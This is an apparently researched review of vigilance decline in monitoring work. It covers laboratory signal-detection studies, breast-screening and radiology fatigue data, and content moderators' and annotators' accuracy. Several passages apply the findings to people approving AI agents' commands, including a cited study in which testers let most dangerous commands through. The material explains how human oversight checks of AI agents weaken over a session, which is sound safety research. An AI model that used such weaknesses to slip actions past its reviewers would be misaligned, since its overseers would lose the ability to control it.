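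A better test is to vary the signal's strength and plot the share of "yes" responses against it, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter threshold moves the whole curve sideways, because observers need a stronger signal before they respond. Poorer discrimination makes the curve less steep. If people sometimes stop attending altogether, they miss some of the strongest signals too, which lowers the top of the curve.

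In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared such curves from the first and last parts of a visual task with 99 young adults. They found evidence for all three changes: a stricter threshold, poorer discrimination and more frequent lapses. But discrimination does not always fall. When another team applied the same method to the large data set mentioned above, they no longer found the apparent loss of discrimination and found more frequent lapses instead. Gyles and colleagues reviewed studies of this type and attributed most of the fall in catch rate to stricter thresholds.

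### Rival explanations

These measurements don't explain why a threshold moves or why people lapse. The best-known explanation is resource depletion, also called overload. It holds that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a demanding task uses up faster than the brain can restore them. The theory predicts that harder tasks produce steeper declines, and that people's judgment worsens even while they are trying.

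Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which performance did fall more when the task was more demanding. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes one in which accuracy fell more when participants had to hold positions in memory. Fraulini and colleagues report that blood flow to the brain slows during a monitoring session, and slows more in tasks that require comparison from memory. That fits depletion, but blood flow might also slow because people have stopped trying.

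Other results conflict with the prediction about difficulty. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments from the 1960s in which J. A. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once. The catch rate was far from perfect throughout, but it barely declined over several hours. H. J. Jerison, however, used three displays and found a decline that began with the first signals.

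Underload theories assume the opposite, that monitoring demands too little. The work is so dull that people begin to respond automatically and their thoughts drift. This predicts more lapses over time, and researchers have found them repeatedly, both in response curves and in studies that interrupt participants to ask what they are thinking about. There is less support for the claim that the work is undemanding. Participants in the number task of Gyles and colleagues rated their mental effort at about 80 out of 100. A compromise, called resource control, holds that people's capacity stays constant but they become worse at keeping it on the task, or choose to use some of it elsewhere. Like depletion, it predicts that less attention reaches the task and that discrimination suffers, so a fall in d′ alone would fit either theory.

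Attention also falls in jumping spiders, so boredom in the human sense probably doesn't fully explain the decline. In a comparison that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, the spiders' rate of correct detections fell from about 57% to 40% in roughly 12 minutes, while the humans' rate fell from about 80% to 70%. Jane Mackworth attributed part of the decline to habituation, which here happens over minutes instead of weeks. If she is right, the risk should be greatest when good and bad items look alike, as permission prompts often do.

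People may also stop attending because they have other things to do. Watching a display takes time from other goals, and the longer someone neglects those goals, the more they give up by continuing to watch. In 1963, Jerison and R. M. Pickett proposed a simple version of this idea, in which observers repeatedly decide whether to look at the display. If they were right, performance should depend on what is at stake and on what else the person could be doing, and it could recover at once without rest.

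Mackworth's phone message fits this account, since it gave the observers a new reason to try but no time off. The danger-zone warning does not fit, because it too should have made watching seem more worthwhile. A direct test would vary the value of the alternatives, which the clock test did not do. The question matters more for AI review than for radar, because a laboratory observer has nothing else to do, while a developer who stops to read a permission prompt is usually in the middle of other work and wants to get back to it.

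People's threshold for reporting a signal can become stricter without any failure of attention. Participants often practise with many signals and then face a task with few. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, a pattern called probability matching. A. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for probability matching as a major cause of the stricter threshold. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig saw it as a by-product of poor training. It may be reasonable for a reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless commands in a row to become less suspicious, but this is dangerous if the next command deletes a database.

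Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover all the evidence and that several causes often operate at once. The field has not settled the matter since, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the cause of the decrement among its central questions.

### Experiments with numbers

Most of this research used lights, tones or moving pointers. Tasks with symbols are more like proposal review, but their results are much less consistent, as the review by Gyles and colleagues shows. In experiments from 1984, J. S. Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection declined over the session when the signal was any pair whose digits differed by no more than one, but gradually improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Another team later failed to reproduce the improvement with complex tasks. In a 2019 experiment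 by Claypoole and colleagues, also with pairs of digits, the detection rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

The experiment by Gyles and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found almost no change in attention or detection over 12 minutes. They asked 180 people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, the screen showed four three-digit numbers as readings from four servers. Normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it, but the two overlapped enough that no single reading was conclusive. A fifth of the items were malicious. The share of items on which people had stopped paying attention rose from about 5% to 7%, but the catch rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

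Their participants' threshold also stayed the same, unlike in most sensory experiments. Gyles and colleagues suggest this was because the instructions gave an explicit number, 500, which people could remember in words. A reviewer's threshold might likewise drift less with a written rule for what to refuse than with a general sense of danger, but the experiment did not test whether an explicit rule helps, because every participant had the number.

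The rarity of the signals may explain why one digit task produced a fall of 35 points and another almost none. Signals made up 2% of items or fewer in the experiment by Claypoole and colleagues and 20% in the one by Gyles and colleagues. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

Gyles and colleagues also question whether d′ means much in some of these tasks. Anyone who looks properly at a 3 and a 4 knows that they differ by one, so a wrong answer is more likely a slip or a guess than the result of weak evidence, and a fall in d′ may be spurious. The same reasoning applies to the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. If testers would recognise the danger when they read such a command, most misses must come from not reading it or from assuming that the test environment made it harmless.

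### How far the findings carry over to proposal review

See considers laboratory results broadly applicable to real monitoring work and cites a study at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Researchers inserted simulated aircraft tracks, indistinguishable from real ones, into the live picture that operators were watching. Averaged over all shifts, time on task had no effect on detection. Detection declined with time on task only on the midnight shift, from midnight to 7 a.m. See calls this entirely consistent with laboratory findings, which seems overstated, because the clock test results imply a decline by day as well. The NORAD study suggests that trained people can sustain detection in real monitoring work, at least when they are not also short of sleep.

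Proposal review differs from the clock test in more than its setting.

| | Clock test | Proposal review |
|---|---|---|
| How common are the signals? | About 1 movement in 150 | Usually rare |
| Does the person learn of misses? | Not in the standard version | Seldom, and often much later |
| Is the signal clear to someone on the alert? | Yes | Sometimes; the screen may not show the relevant fact |
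| How long is the watch? | Two hours without a break | Varies; permission prompts interrupt other work |
| Who sets the pace? | The apparatus | Usually the reviewer |
| What is the routine response? | Do nothing | Approve |
| Do responses affect later items? | No | Often; an agent may try something else after a refusal |

The two conditions at the top of the table give reason to expect attention to fall during proposal review. Mackworth found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, so a lack of feedback probably makes it worse.

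Attention may fall less when people review AI proposals than in the clock test, because a permission prompt or pull request stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. An observer who looks away during a double jump of the clock hand has missed it for good. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971, from the studies then available, that detection does not decline when signals persist. That is encouraging for reviewers who read a proposal before deciding, but a persistent prompt offers little protection when they can clear it with one keypress and get back to work sooner by doing so.

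The most important difference between the clock test and an approval queue may be the routine response. In the clock test, a person whose mind has wandered does nothing and misses the signal. In an approval queue, the reviewer has to act to let each harmless item through, because doing nothing stops the work. The Sustained Attention to Response Task is a closer laboratory match. Digits appear one at a time, and people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The typical error is to press when the 3 appears. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study that linked these errors to a general readiness to press and concluded that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good test of vigilance. A habit of pressing can form quickly and does not require a tired observer, so it could help explain why Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in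 a session.

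## Do radiologists miss more as a reading session goes on?

The NORAD study followed only 16 radar operators. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a count of 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four studies of it in real work. The paper covers breast cancer screening, which produces far more data than radar.

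In breast screening, an expert looks at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and either clears her or recalls her for further tests. About 1 woman in 100 has a cancer that the experts find at screening or that causes symptoms within three years. A recall corresponds to rejecting a proposal, so recalling a healthy woman is a false rejection. Screening programmes eventually learn of many misses when women return with symptoms.

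### Two hundred cases without a break

The study covers 1,069,566 women in England and 360 experts, including radiologists and specially trained radiographers. Two experts read each woman's mammograms. The researchers analysed only the first expert's decisions, because the second could often see what the first had decided. They used the time of each decision to work out how many cases the expert had read since the last break, defined as 20 minutes without a decision. The table gives averages from a statistical model that adjusts for the women's age and screening history.

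| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Mean reading time | Women in whom the expert found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd case | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds | 0.708% |
| 40th case | 3.99% | 64.0 seconds | 0.696% |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds | 0.675% |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds | 0.643% |

Over 200 cases, which take most experts more than two hours, recalls fell by 30% and reading time by 25%. The share of women in whom experts found cancer fell by 9%, but this was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds of finding a cancer to a rise of about 3%). The result also depends on what counts as a break. In the supplementary tables, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the share falls only from 0.704% to 0.687% when a break is defined as eight hours without a decision, and rises slightly when it is defined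 as ten minutes. The study therefore found no reliable decline in cancer detection, but it was not large enough to rule out a modest one.

In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the gap between the first and last rows of the table would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count all of these recalls as unnecessary. But if the fall in cancers found is real, about 1,300 of the women no longer recalled would have cancer.

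To calculate a catch rate, the researchers also needed to count the cancers that screening had missed. They counted 8,761 women whose cancer the experts found at screening and 2,046 who developed symptoms within the next three years. The second group includes women whose cancer no expert could have seen because it grew after the screening appointment. The catch rate showed no significant change over the session either.

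### Were the later cases easier?

Recalls would also fall if women with clear mammograms tended to come late in the list. There was no obvious reason for that, since the lists were in alphabetical order by surname, but the researchers could check because their data came from a trial in which the software showed half of the lists to the two experts in opposite orders. If the order of cases were the cause, recalls would have fallen for experts who read forwards and risen for those who read backwards. Instead, recalls fell and reading became faster in both directions. The cause must therefore lie with the readers and not with the women, at least for the first 60 cases, which are all the published comparison covers.

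Differences between experts could also create a false trend. Experts who read 200 cases without a break might be quick readers who recall few women at any time, just as the testers who reached Anthropic's fiftieth prompt might have been the hasty ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions with at least a minimum number of cases, so that the early and late decisions came from the same sessions. Recalls and reading times still fell at every minimum they tried.

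Experts sometimes set a difficult case aside and return to it later, which would also distort the pattern. The trial software recorded when this happened, and the main analysis excludes those cases. Including them did not change the results.

### A trial that reversed the reading order

The trial tested a remedy for a decline that its designers expected. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if both experts read a batch in the same order, both are tired by the time they reach the last women. If one expert starts from the other end, a fresher reader sees each of those women. That reader should catch some cancers that the tired one misses, so the two should disagree more often, and the colleagues who settle disagreements should then recall more women with cancer. Three years of records from eight screening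 centres suggested that the change would catch one more cancer for every 2,000 women.

Forty-six centres took part for a year each, with 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. Half of the batches contained 35 women or fewer. When an expert opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to be read in the same order by both experts or in opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both experts read in reverse order, so an expert given a reversed list could not tell which group the batch was in.

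| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the two experts disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the extra cancers ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so even its upper end was below the 0.05 points the researchers had hoped for.

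The simplest explanation is that readers had not become worse at finding cancer by the end of a batch, so a fresher colleague had few extra misses to catch. A single reader's odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Recalls by a single reader fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th. (The 2024 study starts from a lower figure partly because it leaves out the first case after each break.) Despite this fall, reversing one reader's order did not change the total number of recalls, possibly because readers differ in what they find suspicious. Two readers who are both quick to recall at the start of a batch may therefore pick different women, in which case reversal spreads the extra recalls more evenly over the batch without changing their total.

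Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, although the decline seen in laboratory studies is usually well under way by then. Experts also often went straight from one batch to the next, so they were not always fresh at the start of a batch. But the opposite order did not help even in batches that both experts read first thing in the day, where they found cancer in 0.83% of women, against 0.88% with the same order. It also did not help at the 16 centres that hid the first expert's decision from the second.

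### The decline in Norway

A study of the Norwegian screening programme did find a decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, who had examined mammograms from 610,104 women. They counted a pause of at least 15 minutes as a break. Between the 10th and the 100th case after a break, the number of cancers that a radiologist flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, or 5%. False alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings, or about 15%. (The English study puts this second fall at 19%, which does not match the Norwegian table.)

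A false alarm here is less serious than a recall. In Norway, two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a joint discussion, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman.

The order in which cases are read can distort the raw results. In the first three cases of a session, radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings, almost twice the rate after the 66th case. In sessions that consisted of a single case, they flagged 47.7. Being more alert at the start of a session cannot explain such high rates. Backmann and colleagues think that when there are delays, radiographers or first readers sometimes tell the next radiologist about a suspicious case, which is then read ahead of the others. They left the first three cases out of their main analysis for this reason. But radiologists could sort the list as they liked. If some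 obvious cancers also moved forward from later positions, the cancers left there would be subtler, and the catch rate would fall even if the readers stayed just as alert.

The Norwegian study also has no record of cancers that both radiologists missed. It counts a cancer as missed by one radiologist only if the other flagged it and further tests confirmed it. This overstates the catch rate, which was 88.6% at the 10th case, 86.9% at the 100th and 82.4% at the 300th.

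Backmann and colleagues suggest that 60 to 70 cases may be a sensible batch. They base this partly on laboratory research on how many minutes people can keep up their attention. Their model gives little support for that range, because it assumes a smooth change with each additional case and so could not have revealed a sudden drop in performance.

### Can one change in threshold explain both countries?

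Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that experts in both countries became stricter about whom to recall, while their ability to recognise cancer stayed the same. They borrow the idea from a model of visual search in which people who rarely find a target search more briefly and need more evidence before reporting one. If experts start out recalling women with even the faintest signs, a stricter threshold mostly reduces recalls of healthy women. If they start out more selective, it also makes them miss more women with cancer. England would be nearer the first case and Norway nearer the second.

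For this difference, the published paper gives detection rates of 42 cancers per 1,000 women in Norway and 88 in England, both ten times too high. Even the corrected rates, 4.2 and 8.8, are not comparable, because the Norwegian rate counts what one radiologist flagged per 1,000 readings, while the English rate counts what two experts found together per 1,000 women. The Norwegian counts of caught and missed cancers imply about 4.9 per 1,000 examinations, still well below the English rate. Part of the remaining gap is expected because England invites women every three years and Norway every two, so cancers in England have more time to grow between appointments.

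The Norwegian radiologists were probably not more selective either. They flagged about 5% of healthy women, at least as high a share as the English experts recalled. By the 100th case, cancers found had fallen by about 5% in both countries. The results may differ mainly because the Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, so a fall of that size was statistically significant there but not in England.

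The next table converts the published averages into discrimination (d′) and decision threshold (c). For England, the calculation assumes that 10 in every 1,000 women have cancer at every position in the session.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2nd case | 71% | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| England, 200th case | 64% | 2.6% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Norway, 10th case | 89% | 5.4% | 2.8 | 0.2 |
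| Norway, 200th case | 85% | 3.9% | 2.8 | 0.4 |

In both countries d′ stays the same and c rises by about 0.2. The levels are not comparable between countries, because the Norwegian catch rate ignores cancers that both radiologists missed. The fall in the English catch rate may be due to chance, but it is almost exactly what a stricter threshold alone would produce. The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. After 200 cases, experts still tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as at the start, but they recall fewer women, both with and without cancer.

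Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Screening experts spare many healthy women a frightening recall and may miss a few more cancers. When a developer reviews an agent's commands, rejecting a safe one often wastes only a few seconds, while approving a dangerous one can destroy a database, so the same shift would usually do harm.

The change is also small next to Anthropic's result. The number of cancers found fell by about 5% over 100 cases, while the number of commands caught fell by about 70% after 50 prompts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, that experts choose when to rest, and that they care about finding cancer. Experts in England must also read at least 5,000 cases a year, compare their results with their peers' and take an annual test. Anthropic's testers had no patient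 to protect and, as far as the published design shows, no feedback on what they had let through.

Shorter experiments show that the pattern extends beyond mammograms. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies in which 8 to 22 participants read 27 to 100 cases, an unusually high share of them abnormal. According to Backmann and colleagues, catch rates and false alarms both fell during the sets of chest X-rays, bone X-rays and chest CT scans, but the effect did not appear in the sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (2024), a study of experts learning to read a quick form of breast MRI, found that both also fell as batches grew. Agreement with the true diagnosis tended to worsen once a batch exceeded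 50 scans. MRI readers examine more images per woman, which may tire them sooner.

### After a full day or night of work

Radiologists' discrimination may be stable over a two-hour session and still decline over a whole working day. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several experiments in which radiologists read test cases with known answers before and after work.

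In the best-known study, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues asked 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) to judge 60 bone examinations, half of which showed a fracture, once before a day of clinical work and once after it. The researchers scored them by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The score does not depend on how readily a reader reports fractures, so a lower score means the reader is worse at telling fracture cases from normal ones.

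The radiologists' area under the ROC curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. If their suspicion ratings follow bell curves of equal width for normal and abnormal images, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was small and that the sample was just large enough to detect it. The other experiments gave mixed results.

| Readers and task | Comparison | Score in the comparison | Score when tired |
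|---|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and residents, bone examinations | Before and after a day's work | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 22 residents, lung nodules on CT | Before and after a day's work | 79% | 75% |
| 22 qualified radiologists, lung nodules on CT | Before and after a day's work | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 40 radiologists, major fractures on CT | 20 rested, 20 after eight hours of work | 0.944 | 0.945 |
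| 12 radiologists and residents, bone X-rays | After a day shift and after a night shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The night shift had by far the largest effect. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, add that both tests in that experiment came at the end of a nine-hour shift, so the difference reflects working at night, not the number of hours. After the night shift, readers took 35.9 seconds per case instead of 24.8, and took longer to first look at a fracture. This decline differs from the one in breast screening, where experts sped up and kept their discrimination. The experiment used only 20 images, but its result agrees with the NORAD result for the midnight shift.

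### When the only measure is disagreement

Hospital records cover far more examinations than these experiments, but they rarely establish the correct reading, so researchers usually count discrepancies, cases where a second radiologist disagrees with the first. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, warns that many discrepancies are reasonable differences of opinion. He describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing what the original reports said. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own earlier reports.

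The largest study by hour of shift is *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, in which Hanna and colleagues examined a year of records, about 2.9 million examinations, from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. A second radiologist or an internal quality check identified discrepancies, and a committee confirmed them. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that major discrepancies in the study were more common in longer shifts, in busier shifts and later in a shift. Aquino and colleagues cite research in which errors occurred on average about nine hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. However, only radiologists on long shifts reach the tenth hour, so in this kind of study a rise at that point may partly reflect who works such shifts and what they read.

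A smaller study followed ten residents who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. The rate of major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final reports doubled from 1% to 2% in the last two hours.

Overnight differences are smaller, and not all studies find them. Aquino and colleagues cite major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. But in an analysis of children's radiology, colleagues flagged the most problems in reports from the evening shift and the fewest in reports from the 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift that followed, although radiologists on that later shift had the highest average volume. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*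 (Huhtanen and colleagues, 2023) found no significant overall rise in errors in the evening or at night, though the published correction adds that residents made more errors at night.

Breast screening again allows a better test, because biopsies confirm the cancers. In an analysis of part of the English trial data, experts were 7% more likely to recall a woman in the evening than at other times, with no significant difference in cancers found. Backmann and colleagues cite their own Norwegian study, in which the catch rate and false alarms both fell over the day. The English and Norwegian results therefore differ on whether the threshold for recalling a woman rises or falls between morning and evening.

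The closest parallel to reviewing AI proposals is at a hospital in Shanghai, where junior radiologists draft reports on emergency scans and senior radiologists correct and approve them before release. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 8,338 of these reports in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*.

| Part of the shift | Drafts with a meaningful correction | Reports per hour |
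|---|---|---|
| Day, first three hours | 28.9% | 30.3 |
| Day, last five hours | 22.2% | 23.6 |
| Night, first six hours | 22.9% | 30.1 |
| Night, last six hours | 19.0% | 10.3 |

The seniors may have made fewer corrections later in the shift because the juniors' drafts improved. The juniors had more time per report and may have learned from earlier corrections. But the seniors were working the same hours, and they may have checked less carefully as the shift went on. To tell which explanation is right, the hospital would have to ask rested radiologists to reread a sample of approved reports without telling them when in the shift each was written.

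### Long sessions with AI assistance

None of these studies compared radiologists' early and late performance when they read with AI help. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton offered some predictions in 2019. If AI removed the straightforward normal cases, the remaining ones would be harder and might tire radiologists more. Abnormal cases would also make up a larger share of what was left, which tends to raise the share of them that radiologists catch. If AI instead marked suspicious areas on every image, its false alarms would interrupt the session and could lead radiologists to recall more healthy patients, as happened with older software of this kind in breast screening.

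These predictions conflict, so AI could affect long sessions differently depending on whether it filters the queue or comments on each case. A screening programme could test both with the methods of the English study: a time for each decision, a random reading order and several years of follow-up. It would also need to record each AI suggestion and whether the radiologist saw it before deciding.

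## Do content moderators and data labellers become less accurate over a shift?

Radiologists learn from biopsies and returning patients which of their decisions were wrong. Content moderators, who decide whether posts on a social network break its rules, make many more decisions but often can check them only against the rulebook. Their work resembles the review of AI proposals in that software picks many of the posts they see.

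### A queue, a policy and a target

Users and automated detectors flag posts, which then wait in a queue. A moderator compares each post with the platform's written policy and leaves it up, restricts it or removes it. Companies record the review time for each decision, often against a target, and calculate an error rate by having someone re-check past decisions, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Removing a post that breaks the rules corresponds to rejecting a bad proposal.

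Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). In an article republished by NRI Affairs, the researchers add that moderators have to be at least 95% accurate. Former YouTube moderators described reviewing 100 to 300 items a day with an expected error rate of 2% to 5%, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*. A moderator in Colombia described 700 to 1,000 cases per shift at 7 to 12 seconds each, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). Those cases would take three hours and 20 minutes at most, so either the shift includes a lot of other work or the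 reported time per case is too low.

Targets have also risen. The Intercept (2020) reported that Facebook contractors' daily viewing time had gone up from 5.5 to 6.3 hours. A Tunisian moderator quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. Many other moderators told the union that productivity bonuses made up to half of their pay.

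This pressure changes decisions even when moderators aren't tired. On some platforms in the Indian study, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also took the quick items first and left the complex ones, so the items late in a shift may be harder. Differences in workload also make shifts hard to compare. A moderator in Portugal told the union that evening staff had more content and fewer people to handle it.

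The mix of cases that people review is also changing. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). AI does half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). UNI Global Union argues that automation leaves people with the more complex cases, so accuracy figures from a few years ago may be a poor guide to how accurate reviewers are today.

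### Distress is a different claim

Many moderators suffer psychological harm. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that many workers describe long-term and possibly irreversible damage, but it finds serious gaps in how researchers measure it. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya that recorded 60 incidents, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. In Kenya, moderators' claims against Meta were still in dispute in November 2026, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

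None of this shows that moderators make more mistakes in the seventh hour than in the first. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), for example, tested whether pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks would reduce stress among more than 300 experienced moderators judging 200 invented posts. Those who had worked as moderators longer found the experience worse, but this finding is about feelings and years in the job, not accuracy over a shift. The same experiment could have tested accuracy over a session by counting errors at each position in the sequence, provided the posts had agreed answers.

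Distress might affect accuracy indirectly, by numbing moderators. Moderators told both UNI Global Union and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that they had become numb to disturbing images, and a numb moderator may need something more extreme before calling a post graphic. But they would still know that the policy forbids images of a beheading. People can also slow down without becoming more tired. In *HateBuffer* (2025), people took longer when a tool softened the wording of hateful posts, but their fatigue scores stayed about the same. Exposure limits and wellness breaks may be worth having for moderators' health, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

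### The figures that platforms keep to themselves

No platform appears to have published its moderators' accuracy by hour of shift or by number of items reviewed. Chatterjee and her colleagues write that there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions.

The platforms probably have the data to test whether moderators become less accurate over a shift. According to TSPA, event logs supply the review times and re-checks supply the errors. If a company kept the time of each re-checked decision, it would only have to match the two records. The sample would not need to be large. If moderators' error rate rose from 5% early in a shift to 7% late in it, about 2,200 re-checked decisions from each part would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The total of 4,400 is about as many decisions as one of the Indian moderators makes in three shifts.

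Meta measures human error, because it compares its AI with its human moderators. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests AI systems caught twice as much content involving adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In November it told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees told the same newspaper that the systems often miss nuance and remove posts they should leave up. Meta's percentages are relative, so they don't show how often human moderators make mistakes or when in a shift they make them.

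The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. For human moderators, the reporting tables that Maynard describes cover the number of staff and their languages. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but there is no equivalent public figure for its human moderators.

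Even an hourly accuracy score could be misleading. In the invented example below, moderators review 1,000 flagged posts early in the shift and 1,000 late, and 100 posts in each set break the rules. Over the shift, the moderators come to require stronger evidence before removing a post, while d′ stays the same.

| Part of the shift | Violating posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Accuracy | d′ |
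|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 93.5% | 2.5 |
| Late | 73 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 94.6% | 2.5 |

The accuracy score improves even though seven more violating posts stay online. To show this, a platform would have to publish misses and wrongful removals separately, which TSPA describes as a regular part of quality checks.

### Does the order of posts change the labels?

Researchers who build training data for AI face a similar problem, and they publish more. Data labellers, or annotators, assign categories to texts and images so that a model can learn from them. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators each labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers compared five versions of the task. In one, annotators chose among the three labels on a single screen. In another, they went through all their tweets once for hate speech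 and again for offensive language.

A 2024 study by Beck and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive when the tweets appeared later. Each annotator labelled at most 50 tweets, which takes far less than a shift. Recalls by breast screening experts fell in a similar way, but biopsies could be used to check those decisions. *Annotation Sensitivity* points out that the truth is difficult to define for hate speech, so we can't calculate what share of hateful tweets the annotators caught. They may have adopted a stricter threshold for marking a tweet, or they may have started choosing "neither" without reading closely. The fall therefore does not establish that the later labels were less accurate.

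Another possible cause is contrast with the preceding items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which cites Beck and colleagues among others on order effects, reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next ones seemed more objective, and gave them lower scores. Similarly, a moderator who has just read several death threats may let an ordinary insult pass. This effect would depend on the last few posts, not on how long the moderator had been working.

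People's judgement can also improve as they see more items. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) each scored five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got slightly higher ones. Workers seem to have scored cautiously until they knew the range, then separated good from bad more clearly. Five items are too few for anyone to tire, so workers who improve at first could easily still get worse later.

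Repetition affects professionals' judgement too. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether the headlines were true or false. Because ratings rose for both, repetition seems to lower the threshold for judging a headline accurate more than it weakens the ability to tell true from false. This could make moderators more lenient towards a false claim they see repeatedly, even when they are rested.

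### Nine million labels

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of labelling quality over time, found almost no decline. It analysed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about the images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The checking task is the closest to reviewing proposals. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks of a given type.

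| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

For the checkers, accuracy means agreement with the majority of three votes. Their time per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, but their agreement did not fall, so practice explains the speedup better than neglect does.

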